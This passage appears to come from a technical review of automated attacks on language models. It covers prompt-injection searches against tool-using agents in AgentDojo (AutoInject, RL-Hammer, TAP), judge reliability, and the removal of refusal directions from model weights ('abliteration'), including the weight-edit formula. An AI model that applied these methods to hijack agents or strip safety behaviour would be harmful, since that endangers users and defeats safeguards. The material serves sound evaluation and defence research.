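When a separate judge counts successes, answers that fool only the guiding judge no longer count, but answers that fool both still do, and the audit shows that these are common. Giving the final judge one chosen answer per request, instead of every answer the attack produced, also helps because the attack then can't succeed by producing answers until the final judge wrongly accepts one.

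Human checks can catch the mistakes that judges share. *Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, lists the lack of manual verification as a common problem. Since judges' precision varies so much, a tester needs to check a separate sample of flagged answers by hand for each attack and model.

The IHO team aimed for 100 labels per pairing. If 30 of 100 flagged answers turn out to be harmful, the true precision probably lies between about 21% and 39%. Multiplying a reported 90% success rate by that precision gives a corrected rate between 19% and 35%. That is enough to show that 90% is wrong, but not to tell apart two attacks with similar results. Labelling some unflagged answers as well would show whether the judge is missing harmful ones.

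*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged answers are really harmful, three independent ones give a 66% chance that at least one is. The number of tries also has to be limited, because a judge with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about ten of every 1,000 harmless answers, and an attack with enough tries could collect three flagged answers without producing a harmful one.

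The audit team also offers ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests that judges assess more reliably. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on these requests. The team chose them based on how well the judges had done on the labelled answers, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Testing only these requests may also leave out harms that are important but difficult to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

A report that applies a precision correction should give the uncorrected rate, the number of tries, the number of flagged answers and the human labels used to estimate precision. Testers have much less need for such corrections when a program can check the outcome directly, for example by looking up whether an agent sent a payment.

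## Learning from executed tool calls (AutoInject)

A program can check whether an agent sent an email or paid a bill, but its yes-or-no result can't rank failed attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train a small language model to write prompt injections, using such a check to score them. Their method, AutoInject, adds a graded signal that can guide training before any attack succeeds.

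### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose the cooking assistant can read recipe pages and order groceries. A user asks it to summarise a page whose comments contain an attacker's hidden instruction to order ten bags of flour. A jailbreak succeeds with any text that contains the forbidden content, but this attack succeeds only if the assistant calls its ordering tool with the right item and quantity. The assistant might reply "Sure, I'll order the flour" but order nothing, or order only one bag. A search that makes agreement more likely, as GCG's does, would reward both failures.

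In their TAP attacks on agents, Hofer and colleagues measured how often an agent that appeared to agree to an injected task then carried it out. A judge model scored the agent's intent to follow the injection from its first response, and a program checked what the agent then did. On the open model Qwen3 4B, the judge passed every attack that succeeded, but only 52.3% of the attacks it passed had succeeded. On GPT-5, which rarely carried out injected tasks, that share was 29.4%.

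### How AgentDojo checks an action

Both teams ran their attacks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has tools for the agent and a stored state, such as the contents of an inbox or a list of transactions. Every attacker task comes with a short function that inspects this state after the agent has finished. In the flour example, the function would look for a new order of ten bags. A second function checks whether the agent also completed the user's task.

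Debenedetti and colleagues rejected a judge model for this job because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Their functions avoid that problem, but a failed check doesn't always mean the agent resisted the injection. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked, so more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

A test case pairs one user task with one attacker task from the same environment. The first version had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks in the workspace, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking:

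40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 pairs

Chen and colleagues count 949 pairs. The extra 320 are exactly the number that eight more workspace attacker tasks would add, and the paper includes workspace tasks numbered as high as 13. If so, the workspace supplies 560 of the 949 pairs. Hofer and colleagues found it the hardest of the four environments to attack, so a success rate on the full benchmark can be far lower than one on banking alone.

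### The three parts of the reward

AutoInject's attacker model is Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is tiny by current standards. It writes a short suffix that follows a fixed message containing the attacker's instruction. The program puts both into the simulated email or web page, runs the agent and computes a reward:

R = α r_sec + β r_util + γ r_pref

The security score r_sec is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The optional utility score r_util is 1 if the agent also completed the user's task. It is included because a user who gets the expected result is less likely to notice the attack. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

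The last part, r_pref, compares the new suffix with the best one so far, meaning the one with the highest reward. A feedback model, usually GPT-4o mini, reads both suffixes along with the two tasks. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a 1 if it expects the new suffix to work better, or a 0 if it doesn't. The score is the probability it gives to 1, as a share of the two:

r_pref = p(1) / (p(1) + p(0))

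If the feedback model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "0" a probability of 0.36, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The score is graded even when neither suffix has ever worked. Its weight γ shrinks as the search uses up its query budget, so real successes count for more later.

### Why learning stalls when every attempt fails

The attacker model learns through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The attacker writes a group of suffixes for one pair, and each suffix i gets an *advantage*:

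Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes suffixes with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four suffixes all fail and the reward contains only the security score, the formula gives 0 / 0. Programs usually turn this into 0 by adding a tiny number to the denominator, so the attacker learns nothing from the suffixes, as with equal scores in REINFORCE.

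Now let the feedback model give the four failed suffixes comparison scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

√[(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) / 4] = √0.05 ≈ 0.224

The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The attacker moves towards the fourth suffix, although the agent ignored all four.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Comparison scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same four advantages, so a slight preference can affect the attacker's training as much as a strong one. For the same reason, shrinking γ makes no difference while all the suffixes fail and the comparison is the only part of the reward that varies. γ matters only when another part varies too. If a success is worth 1, γ is 0.5, and the suffix with the comparison score of 0.2 works, the rewards are 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the advantages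 are about 1.70, −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. The suffix that the feedback model scored lowest then has the largest advantage because it succeeded.

The utility score can also break the tie, but not always usefully. If every injection fails, this part of the reward goes to suffixes that let the agent finish the user's task, perhaps because the agent ignored them.

### A prediction beside two observations

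The security and utility scores measure what the agent did. In the comparison, the feedback model predicts what the agent will do from the text of two suffixes, without access to the agent's response. The model's instructions also favour suffixes that look sophisticated or hard to detect, though neither quality necessarily makes an agent act. The comparison is therefore a proxy, like GCG's fixed opening or a judge's score. A bad prediction can waste queries without inflating the success rate, because AgentDojo's functions count the successes.

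*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attack that gets graded rewards from behaviour alone. Like AutoInject, it trains an attacker model with GRPO and uses a program to check whether the target called the right tool. With a plain yes-or-no reward, its success rate was about 60% on Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero on models with defences against injection. Training the attacker on an easy model before a hard one didn't help, because it overfitted to the easy one.

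RL-Hammer attacks an easy model and a hard one at the same time. The reward is 1 if both models carry out the injected task, w if only the hard one does, 1 − w if only the easy one does, and 0 if neither does, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Early in training, successes on the easy model distinguish better suffixes from worse ones, and some of the better ones also begin to work on the hard model. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely put a second model into the target's environment. But a developer testing its own agent can easily do so.

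Adding extra rewards can reintroduce reward gaming, even when the success check is reliable. Wen and colleagues noticed that RL-Hammer kept producing the same trick, so they added a reward for variety. The attacker earned it by changing capitalisation or putting an irrelevant question before the same injection.

### Results against fixed templates

Chen and colleagues first compared AutoInject with six hand-written templates from AgentDojo. Most of the target models were small, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The table gives the best template for each model.

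| Target | Task pairs | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 23.60% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4o mini | 949 | 22.87% | 50.37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 20.48% | 47.97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 949 | 8.01% | 39.62% |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 1.60% | 11.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144, banking only | 5.69% | 12.59% |

Testing with the templates alone would have made GPT-5-nano look almost immune. However, each template is a single fixed text, while AutoInject can run the agent up to 260 times on each pair, stopping early once an attempt completes both tasks. AutoInject's advantage in the table therefore reflects both learning and many more tries.

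The Claude row is less reliable than the others. All of its nonzero template rates match whole numbers of successes out of 949, and none do out of 144. The template results therefore probably cover the full benchmark, while AutoInject's result covers only banking. The team also reached Claude through a service that adds Amazon's filter, so the row measures the model and the filter together.

It is also unclear how much the fixed message in front of the suffix contributes to the attack's success. The main text describes it as AgentDojo's direct instruction, which succeeds on only 0.53% of pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The appendix shows a message written as if it came from the user and labels it an "important instruction" template, and the template of that name reaches 23.60%. The suffix and the repeated tries add much more if the fixed message is the direct instruction than if it is the template.

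AutoInject's utility figures don't show that its suffixes help agents do the user's task. Some agents' measured completion rates were higher under attack than without it, rising from 75.00% to 98.52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 80.41% to 90.20% for GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the utility reward, but the way they count utility is a simpler explanation. If no attack on a pair succeeds, the pair counts as completed when the agent finishes the user task in at least one of the attempts. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time would complete it at least once in three independent tries 98% of the time.

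### Results against other optimised attacks

Comparisons with other searches are closer. On 80 pairs that Hofer and colleagues had chosen, the reported success rates were:

| Attack | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Random changes to the best suffix | 30.0% | 26.25% |
| TAP | 36.6% | Not tested |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

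AutoInject's lead over evolutionary search on Qwen is two pairs out of 80. Its lead over TAP depends on which model writes TAP's injections. TAP's 36.6% came with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model, and Hofer and colleagues got 44.6% with GPT-5. AutoInject came close to the higher figure with a far smaller attacker model, but that model had to be trained.

The teams also counted successes differently. The GCG and TAP figures come from an earlier master's thesis and are averages over repeated runs. Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, reports that TAP's rate on Qwen reaches 72.5% if one success in several independent runs is enough. AutoInject's search can stop once it finds a success, so its figure may be closer to that more generous count.

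The methods differed more clearly on a harder target. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on 36.57% of pairs and evolutionary search on 13.9%. Both used the same small model to write suffixes, the same feedback model and the same limit of 260 queries. The evolutionary search was based on one by Nasr and colleagues, which originally used a much stronger model, 800 queries and the agent's full text output. AutoInject therefore did better with a small model and few queries, but the comparison doesn't show how the original search would have done.

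Chen and colleagues also kept AutoInject's reward but replaced the trained attacker with random changes to the best suffix so far. Across the full benchmark, the success rate fell from 47.97% to 45.03% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 11.49% to 4.84% on GPT-5-nano and from 58.00% to 34.04% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training thus made little difference on GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, and a large difference on GPT-5-nano, the hardest. The benefit did not consistently increase with difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was also easy to attack but showed the largest drop in percentage points.

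### How much comes from trying again

The most revealing experiment removes AutoInject's training and its comparison, separately and together. Without training, the attacker model still writes suffixes, but its weights stay fixed. Without the comparison, only the two observed scores remain. With both removed, the program samples suffixes from the untrained model and keeps any that work.

| Version, on banking tasks | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
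|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without the comparison | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

On GPT-4.1-nano, repeated sampling without learning broke 90.51% of the banking pairs, and the full method raised this by only about 7 percentage points, to 97.69%. Sampling can reach such a rate even with weak suffixes. If all pairs were equally hard and the tries independent, a 0.9% chance of success per try would be enough over 260 tries, since 1 − 0.991^260 ≈ 90%. Reporting only the 97.69% would make the learning look far more important than it was.

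On GPT-5-nano, the full method raised the success rate from 17.36% to 36.57%, a gain of about 19 points. Adding the comparison alone raised it by about 2 points and adding training alone by about 8, so the two parts worked much better together. This fits the argument about stalled learning. When most groups contain no success, training achieves little unless it can learn from the ranking of failed suffixes, and the ranking has little effect without training.

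The exact size of each contribution is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals on GPT-5-nano overlap, at 29% to 45% for the full method and 19% to 33% without the comparison, and the listed settings give only one random seed. Several rates, including 97.69% and 36.57%, are also impossible with exactly 144 pairs, so some versions probably ran on slightly fewer.

The banking figures also don't represent the whole benchmark. GPT-5-nano's rate was 36.57% on banking but 11.49% across all 949 pairs. If both come from the same runs, the rate in the other three environments was about 7%.

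### What access buys against Meta-SecAlign

Meta-SecAlign trains a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in the data it reads. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that, on the open model Qwen3.6 27B, this training cut the success rate of fixed attacks in AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of user tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Three teams have attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, the largest version, with different kinds of access. Chen and colleagues used 32 AgentDojo pairs, chosen as the hardest in each environment. Five of the six templates failed on every pair, and the sixth succeeded on one (3.12%). AutoInject succeeded on 7 (21.88%). With so few pairs, AutoInject's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 39%. Even so, the defence clearly stops known templates better than an attacker who can adapt.

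*Claudini* (2026) describes attacks with white-box access. Coding agents such as Claude Code wrote, tested and revised new optimisation algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. The agents developed these algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random strings of tokens. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning.

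The attacker in that test wanted the model to output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction, a much simpler goal than a tool call. The loss therefore measured the goal directly, as in GCG's exact-string tests.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B | Access | Goal | Test cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best template | None | Tool call in AgentDojo | 32 | 3.12% |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 runs per pair | Tool call in AgentDojo | 32 | 21.88% |
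| RL-Hammer | Runs of the smaller 8B version | Tool call in InjecAgent | 100 | 99% |
| Best earlier method, tuned | Weights and gradients | One fixed word | 50 | 82% |
| *Claudini*'s best methods | Weights and gradients | One fixed word | 50 | 100% |

RL-Hammer reached 99% on the same model without access to its weights or gradients, so the step from 21.88% to 100% does not measure the value of white-box access. Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B together with an undefended Llama, and the injections transferred to the 70B version. In the same tests, GCG had access to the 70B model's gradients and reached only 5%. InjecAgent is easier than AgentDojo in one respect, because the agent receives a single piece of malicious data in a simulated step, whereas an AgentDojo agent has to work out how to complete a task that may need many tool calls.

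Gradients may not help much with tool calls. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided swaps with random ones in two AgentDojo environments, the success rate on Qwen3 4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. Comparisons that hold the task fixed show the effect of access more clearly. Being able to run the agent repeatedly raised the number of successful pairs from 1 to 7 in AgentDojo, and better algorithms raised the success rate from 82% to 100% when attackers already had the weights.

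None of the attacks in the table needed a probe to detect whether the model was about to refuse. Even *Claudini*'s attacks, which had full access to the model's activations, minimised a loss on the model's output.

### Reusing suffixes on other models and tasks

An attacker who hides text in a stranger's email usually can't watch 260 trial runs, so the realistic alternative is to optimise a suffix on a copy of an agent and hope it transfers to the target. Chen and colleagues tested transfer by training AutoInject and RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano and trying the resulting attacks on other models. One test used a single attacker task across the 16 banking user tasks, and the other used eight task pairs from all four environments.

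| Target | Banking: AutoInject | Banking: RL-Hammer | Mixed pairs: AutoInject | Mixed pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Not reported | Not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

AutoInject usually did better than RL-Hammer, with much less training. Its suffixes came from five successful source pairs with at most 260 queries each, whereas RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries. RL-Hammer's 25.0% success rate on GPT-5-nano came entirely from two of the eight pairs, both of them banking pairs that resembled its training tasks.

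But with only eight pairs, each is worth 12.5 points in a single run. Gemini 2.5 Flash's jump from 1.7% to 55.8% shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of tasks. According to the paper's text, AutoInject has a significant advantage on four of the five models in the mixed test, but the paper's table marks only three. The attacks also often disrupted the user's task in that test, which would make them easier to notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed half of the user tasks without an attack and only 6.7% with AutoInject's suffixes.

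Reusing one suffix across the whole benchmark was much less effective than optimising for each pair. AutoInject repeatedly produced nonsense suffixes built around a liturgical word. The most successful of them worked on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about 7%, well below the best hand-written template's 23.60%. On GPT-5-nano, the same suffix worked on two pairs. The team suspects that the word came from example suffixes in the attacker model's instructions rather than from training.

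### Transfer to stronger models

In a separate study, Hofer and colleagues found weak transfer to frontier models, though they used GCG's suffixes and not AutoInject's. They took injections that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on seven other models. Within the Qwen family, success rates were between about 22% and 36%, even on a model with 235 billion parameters. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were below 2%, and the highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%. A shared model family seems to have mattered more than similar size. Optimising on several models at once, instead of only one, might have improved transfer.

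RL-Hammer also did better against GPT-5 when it trained on the target itself than when it trained on another model. On InjecAgent, an attacker trained on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini succeeded on 72% of tasks against GPT-5, while one trained on GPT-4o succeeded on only 1%. Attacks sometimes transferred between developers' models, as the GPT-4o attacker reached 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An outsider may therefore gain more from querying the actual target than from having the weights of a different model.

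### The cost and the signals it needs

Each of those queries is a complete run of an agent. With a budget of 260 runs for each of 949 pairs, testing one model could take up to about 247,000 runs. Chen and colleagues report that a pair that uses its whole budget takes about an hour and a half on one older graphics card. Most of that time is spent waiting for the target model, so a faster card would save little.

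The attacker also needs to know the outcome of an attack. They can often get the security score from outside by checking whether an email or payment arrived. The utility score is harder to get because it depends on whether another user's task succeeded. Developers testing their own agents have both scores, as does an attacker who builds a private copy of the environment. AutoInject can run without the utility score, but its main results all used it.

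### Agents that ask before acting

AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. When Chen and colleagues tried Claude Haiku 4.5, it consistently asked for clarification first, which broke the test procedure. GPT-5 often did the same in Hofer and colleagues' experiments, even when the injection included an instruction not to ask. AgentDojo counts such a run as a failed attack because the environment's state hasn't changed.

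In one of those runs, an injection was disguised as payment details in a bill. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and requested confirmation, but the payment it proposed already included the attacker's details. The user's safety then depended on how carefully they read the warning, and someone in a hurry might have approved the transfer. An automated check of the final state can't measure that risk unless the test also simulates the user's reply.

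Other defences make an agent commit to a fixed sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data, so that an injected instruction can't add a new one. Chen and colleagues concede that AutoInject doesn't apply to such agents, but argue that fixing the plan removes much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, an assistant that has to read a recipe to find out which ingredients to buy can't specify every purchase in advance.

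## Using the refusal direction to edit a model or steer a search

Most of the attacks described so far use only a model's output. An attacker who has the model's weights can also use its activations, usually through the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. An attacker can use the direction to edit the model or to guide a search for a prompt.

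### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at every layer for the tokens that follow the request and mark the end of the user's turn. These tokens are the same in every prompt, and the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them. Let μ be the mean activation over the harmful requests at one layer and token, and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate direction is their difference,

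r = μ − ν,

and r̂ is r divided by its own length.

Suppose the cooking assistant's activations have only three numbers. They average (4, 1, 5) for pancake requests and (1, 1, 1) for other recipes. Dividing the difference, (3, 0, 4), by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation's refusal reading, also called its projection, is the sum of its three numbers weighted by those in r̂. The average pancake request has a reading of 6.4 and the average other recipe 1.4.

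Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour. The test shows that the direction affects refusals, but not what it represents. The researchers caution that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

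### Removing it

To remove a direction from an activation x, a program subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If a request gives the cooking assistant the activation (2, −1, 4), the reading is 4.4. The edited activation is

(2, −1, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.64, −1, 0.48).

After the edit, the activation has no component along the refusal direction and is otherwise unchanged. The program repeats the edit at every layer and token because, if it didn't, a later layer could add that component back.

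An attacker can get the same effect by changing the weights once. A model's activations are running totals, to which each component adds its output. If the matrix W produces one of these outputs, the attacker replaces it with

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W.

Since r̂ᵀ r̂ = 1, r̂ᵀ W′ = 0, so the component can no longer add anything along r̂. Once the attacker has edited every such matrix, the running total never contains the direction. The edit, which practitioners call abliteration, needs no gradients and no examples of harmful answers, and for a model with 70 billion parameters it cost less than $5 in computing. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that automated tools for it are publicly available and that many edited models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

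Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with published jailbreaks on 159 HarmBench requests, using HarmBench's judge. On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests and GCG on 79.5%, although GCG optimised a new suffix for each request, while the same edit was used for all of them. On Llama 2 7B, the edit succeeded on only 22.6% of requests with the model's default system prompt, but on 79.9% without it. HarmBench's rules require the system prompt, but someone who can edit the weights can also leave it out, so the higher figure better shows what this attacker can do.

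The edited models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but consistently worse on TruthfulQA. That test includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

### What the attacker has to control

An attacker needs control of the running model to edit its activations, and a copy of the weights to edit those. Either way, the harmful answers come from the copy that the attacker controls, so a company that serves the same model to its customers is unaffected. An attacker may also need weights and activations to find a prompt, but anyone can then type that prompt into another copy of the model, including one that a company offers through a chat window.

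An edit is also a more precise intervention than a prompt. It sets the refusal reading to exactly zero everywhere and leaves the request unchanged. A prompt can change activations only by changing the input, which is likely to change much else as well. An edited model's answers therefore show what the model does without the refusal direction, but there may be no prompt with the same effect.

### One direction or several

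Removing one direction doesn't work equally well on every model. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that a single average hides variation among harmful requests. They fit a grid of 16 points to the activations from 4,000 harmful requests, each representing a different region, and subtract the harmless mean from each point to get 16 candidate directions, many of them similar. They then search for the set of two to seven directions whose removal leads to the most harmful answers on validation requests, according to a judge.

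The team compared this edit with removing a single difference-in-means direction and with two prompt attacks, GCG and simple adaptive attacks (SAA). SAA puts each request into a fixed template and improves a suffix by random search. The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench requests for five of the eight models.

| Model | One direction removed | Several removed | GCG | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
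| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 59.11% | 32.70% | 57.90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.09% | 88.05% | 1.90% | 91.20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.98% | 95.97% | 38.36% | 94.30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.93% | 96.27% | 5.03% | 93.71% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 5.03% | 25.79% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

On Llama 3 8B, SAA succeeded on 145 requests and removing several directions succeeded on 140, so a prompt attack that uses no activations did as well as the better edit. Across the seven undefended models, SAA came within about 3 points of that edit on four and was 6 to 12 points behind on the other three. The edit had a large lead over both prompt attacks only on the defended Mistral.

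GCG's 1.90% on Llama 3 8B is far below the 35% and 44.5% that other teams measured. The set-ups differ, but the gap between GCG and SAA here probably has more to do with how this experiment ran GCG than with output-based attacks in general.

Piras and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each model, and their choice always matched the highest test score, which slightly favours the method. Removing seven directions from every model would have lowered the rate by at most 1.3 points on the undefended models, and from 25.79% to 18.25% on the defended one.

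A larger problem is that the comparison changes both the number of directions removed and how they are chosen. The judge-guided search chose among sets of two or more directions, but the single direction was a plain difference of means. On Llama 3 8B, the result rose from 15.09% with the single direction to 82.38% with two, and part of that gain could come from choosing directions better, not from removing more of them. A rival method in the same experiment removes a single direction but optimises it by gradient descent. It reached 91.82% on Gemma 2 9B, close to the result for several directions, but only 32.07% on Llama 3 8B. The difference of means therefore seems to have been a poor choice of direction on Gemma, while a better single direction helped much less on Llama 3.

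The more successful edit also relied on a behavioural objective. The 16 candidates came from the activations, but the choice of which ones to remove depended on how a judge rated finished answers. Apparently the same HarmBench judge was then used to count the successes.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views of refusal. It computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, but adding any of them to the activations has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, both when it should and when it shouldn't. But removing directions leaves other components of refusal in place. Adding one direction can therefore be enough to cause a refusal, even if an attacker has to remove several to prevent it.

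### Do larger models need more directions removed?

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested this on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models that write out their reasoning before answering. The method trains a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and finds the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows how often the edited models gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests.

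| Model | Unedited | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction had little effect on the 8B and 14B models. The ordinary difference of means did no better, with success rates of 7% and 6%. As a control, Winninger removed up to ten random directions from these two models, and their refusal rates didn't change. On the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so some of the effect on this model may come from general damage.

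The extra directions affect the model differently from the main one. When Winninger added the main direction to the activations of Qwen3 8B, the model refused harmless requests. Adding the second direction caused a few refusals and then nonsense, and adding any of the next three had no clear effect. Yet removing the extra directions along with the main one raised the success rate from 20% to 73%.

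The 14B result is the hardest to interpret. The model gave harmful answers only 19% of the time even with five directions removed, which could mean that its refusals are spread over many more directions. But its score on a general knowledge test also fell after the edit. Winninger can't explain the drop and suggests it may be a limitation of the method. An edit that damages the model without affecting the refusal mechanism would produce the same low success rate.

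Size also can't be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the first-generation Qwen 72B and got a success rate of 78%. That model is five times as large as Qwen3 14B but much older, so changes in training may matter more than the number of parameters. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which vulnerability to the edit depended on safety training and architecture, not size.

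Young's own experiments compare an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate on 972 harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point below the older release's to 37 points above it. With an edit that optimises the weight changes directly instead of estimating a direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. In the Gemma pair, the newer model appeared harder to edit only because of requests for malicious code, and it was easier to edit on the public sets of requests. Newer models are therefore not consistently harder to edit, and Winninger's pattern may be specific to Qwen3 or to his method.

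### Training refusals that are harder to remove

If training does matter, developers may be able to make the edit less effective. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the single direction to repetitive phrasing in the refusals used as training data. When thousands of examples teach a model to begin refusals with the same word, each example pushes the activations in roughly the same direction, which makes that word more likely. Refusals then come to depend on that direction, and an attacker can remove it in one step.

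Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. If the vectors form the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one direction and 4 if they are spread evenly over four directions. For the first words of the training refusals, represented as one vector per refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is therefore 1 if every refusal the cooking assistant learns begins with "I", and 4 if a quarter each begin with "I", "Sorry", "That" and "Pancakes".

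Labunets tested whether this variety carries over to the activations by training copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens in the training refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the copies. He compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their activations, and removing one direction reduced their refusals less.

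This is an easy change to make to the training data, but the experiment used one small model and did not test the removal of several directions, which is the obvious response for an attacker. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

Young's review of earlier work includes larger effects from other kinds of training. In models trained to write longer refusals, which spread the signal over more tokens, the edit reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Defences meant to stop attackers from retraining a model on harmful examples offered far less protection. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who could pick the best of 96 edits still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against them.

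### Activation-Guided GCG

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, use the refusal direction to find a prompt instead of editing the model. Their attack, Activation-Guided GCG, keeps GCG's token-swapping search but replaces the target phrase with a new objective, finding a suffix that lowers the refusal reading.

Using the refusal direction to steer the search removes a weakness of GCG's loss, which gives no credit for compliance that starts with unexpected words. However, a suffix can lower the reading along the refusal direction without making the model carry out the request.

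The team tried several versions of the loss. Let h(l, p) be the activation at layer l and token p. The single-site version uses one layer l\* and one token p\*, where removing the direction had done most to reduce refusals:

L_single = (r̂ · h(l\*, p\*))²

The all-site version averages the same quantity over all L layers and P tokens:

L_all = (1 / LP) Σ_l Σ_p (r̂ · h(l, p))²

Suppose the cooking assistant has only two layers and two tokens, so there are four places to take a reading.

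| Suffix | Reading at the chosen place | Reading at each of the other three | Single-site loss | All-site loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 12.06 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The single-site search keeps A, although the refusal signal is still strong everywhere else and could lead to a refusal. The all-site search keeps B. Its loss is closer to direct removal, which also covers every layer and token. But a suffix can lower this loss only to a limited extent, because a language model processes text from left to right and the suffix can't affect the readings at the request tokens before it.

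Both losses square the reading, so they are lowest at zero and penalise a reading of −2 as much as one of 2. Harmless requests don't necessarily have readings near zero, and in the earlier example they averaged 1.4. Another version drops the square at the single site, so the search can keep lowering the reading below zero.

### A 91% success rate that falls to 1%

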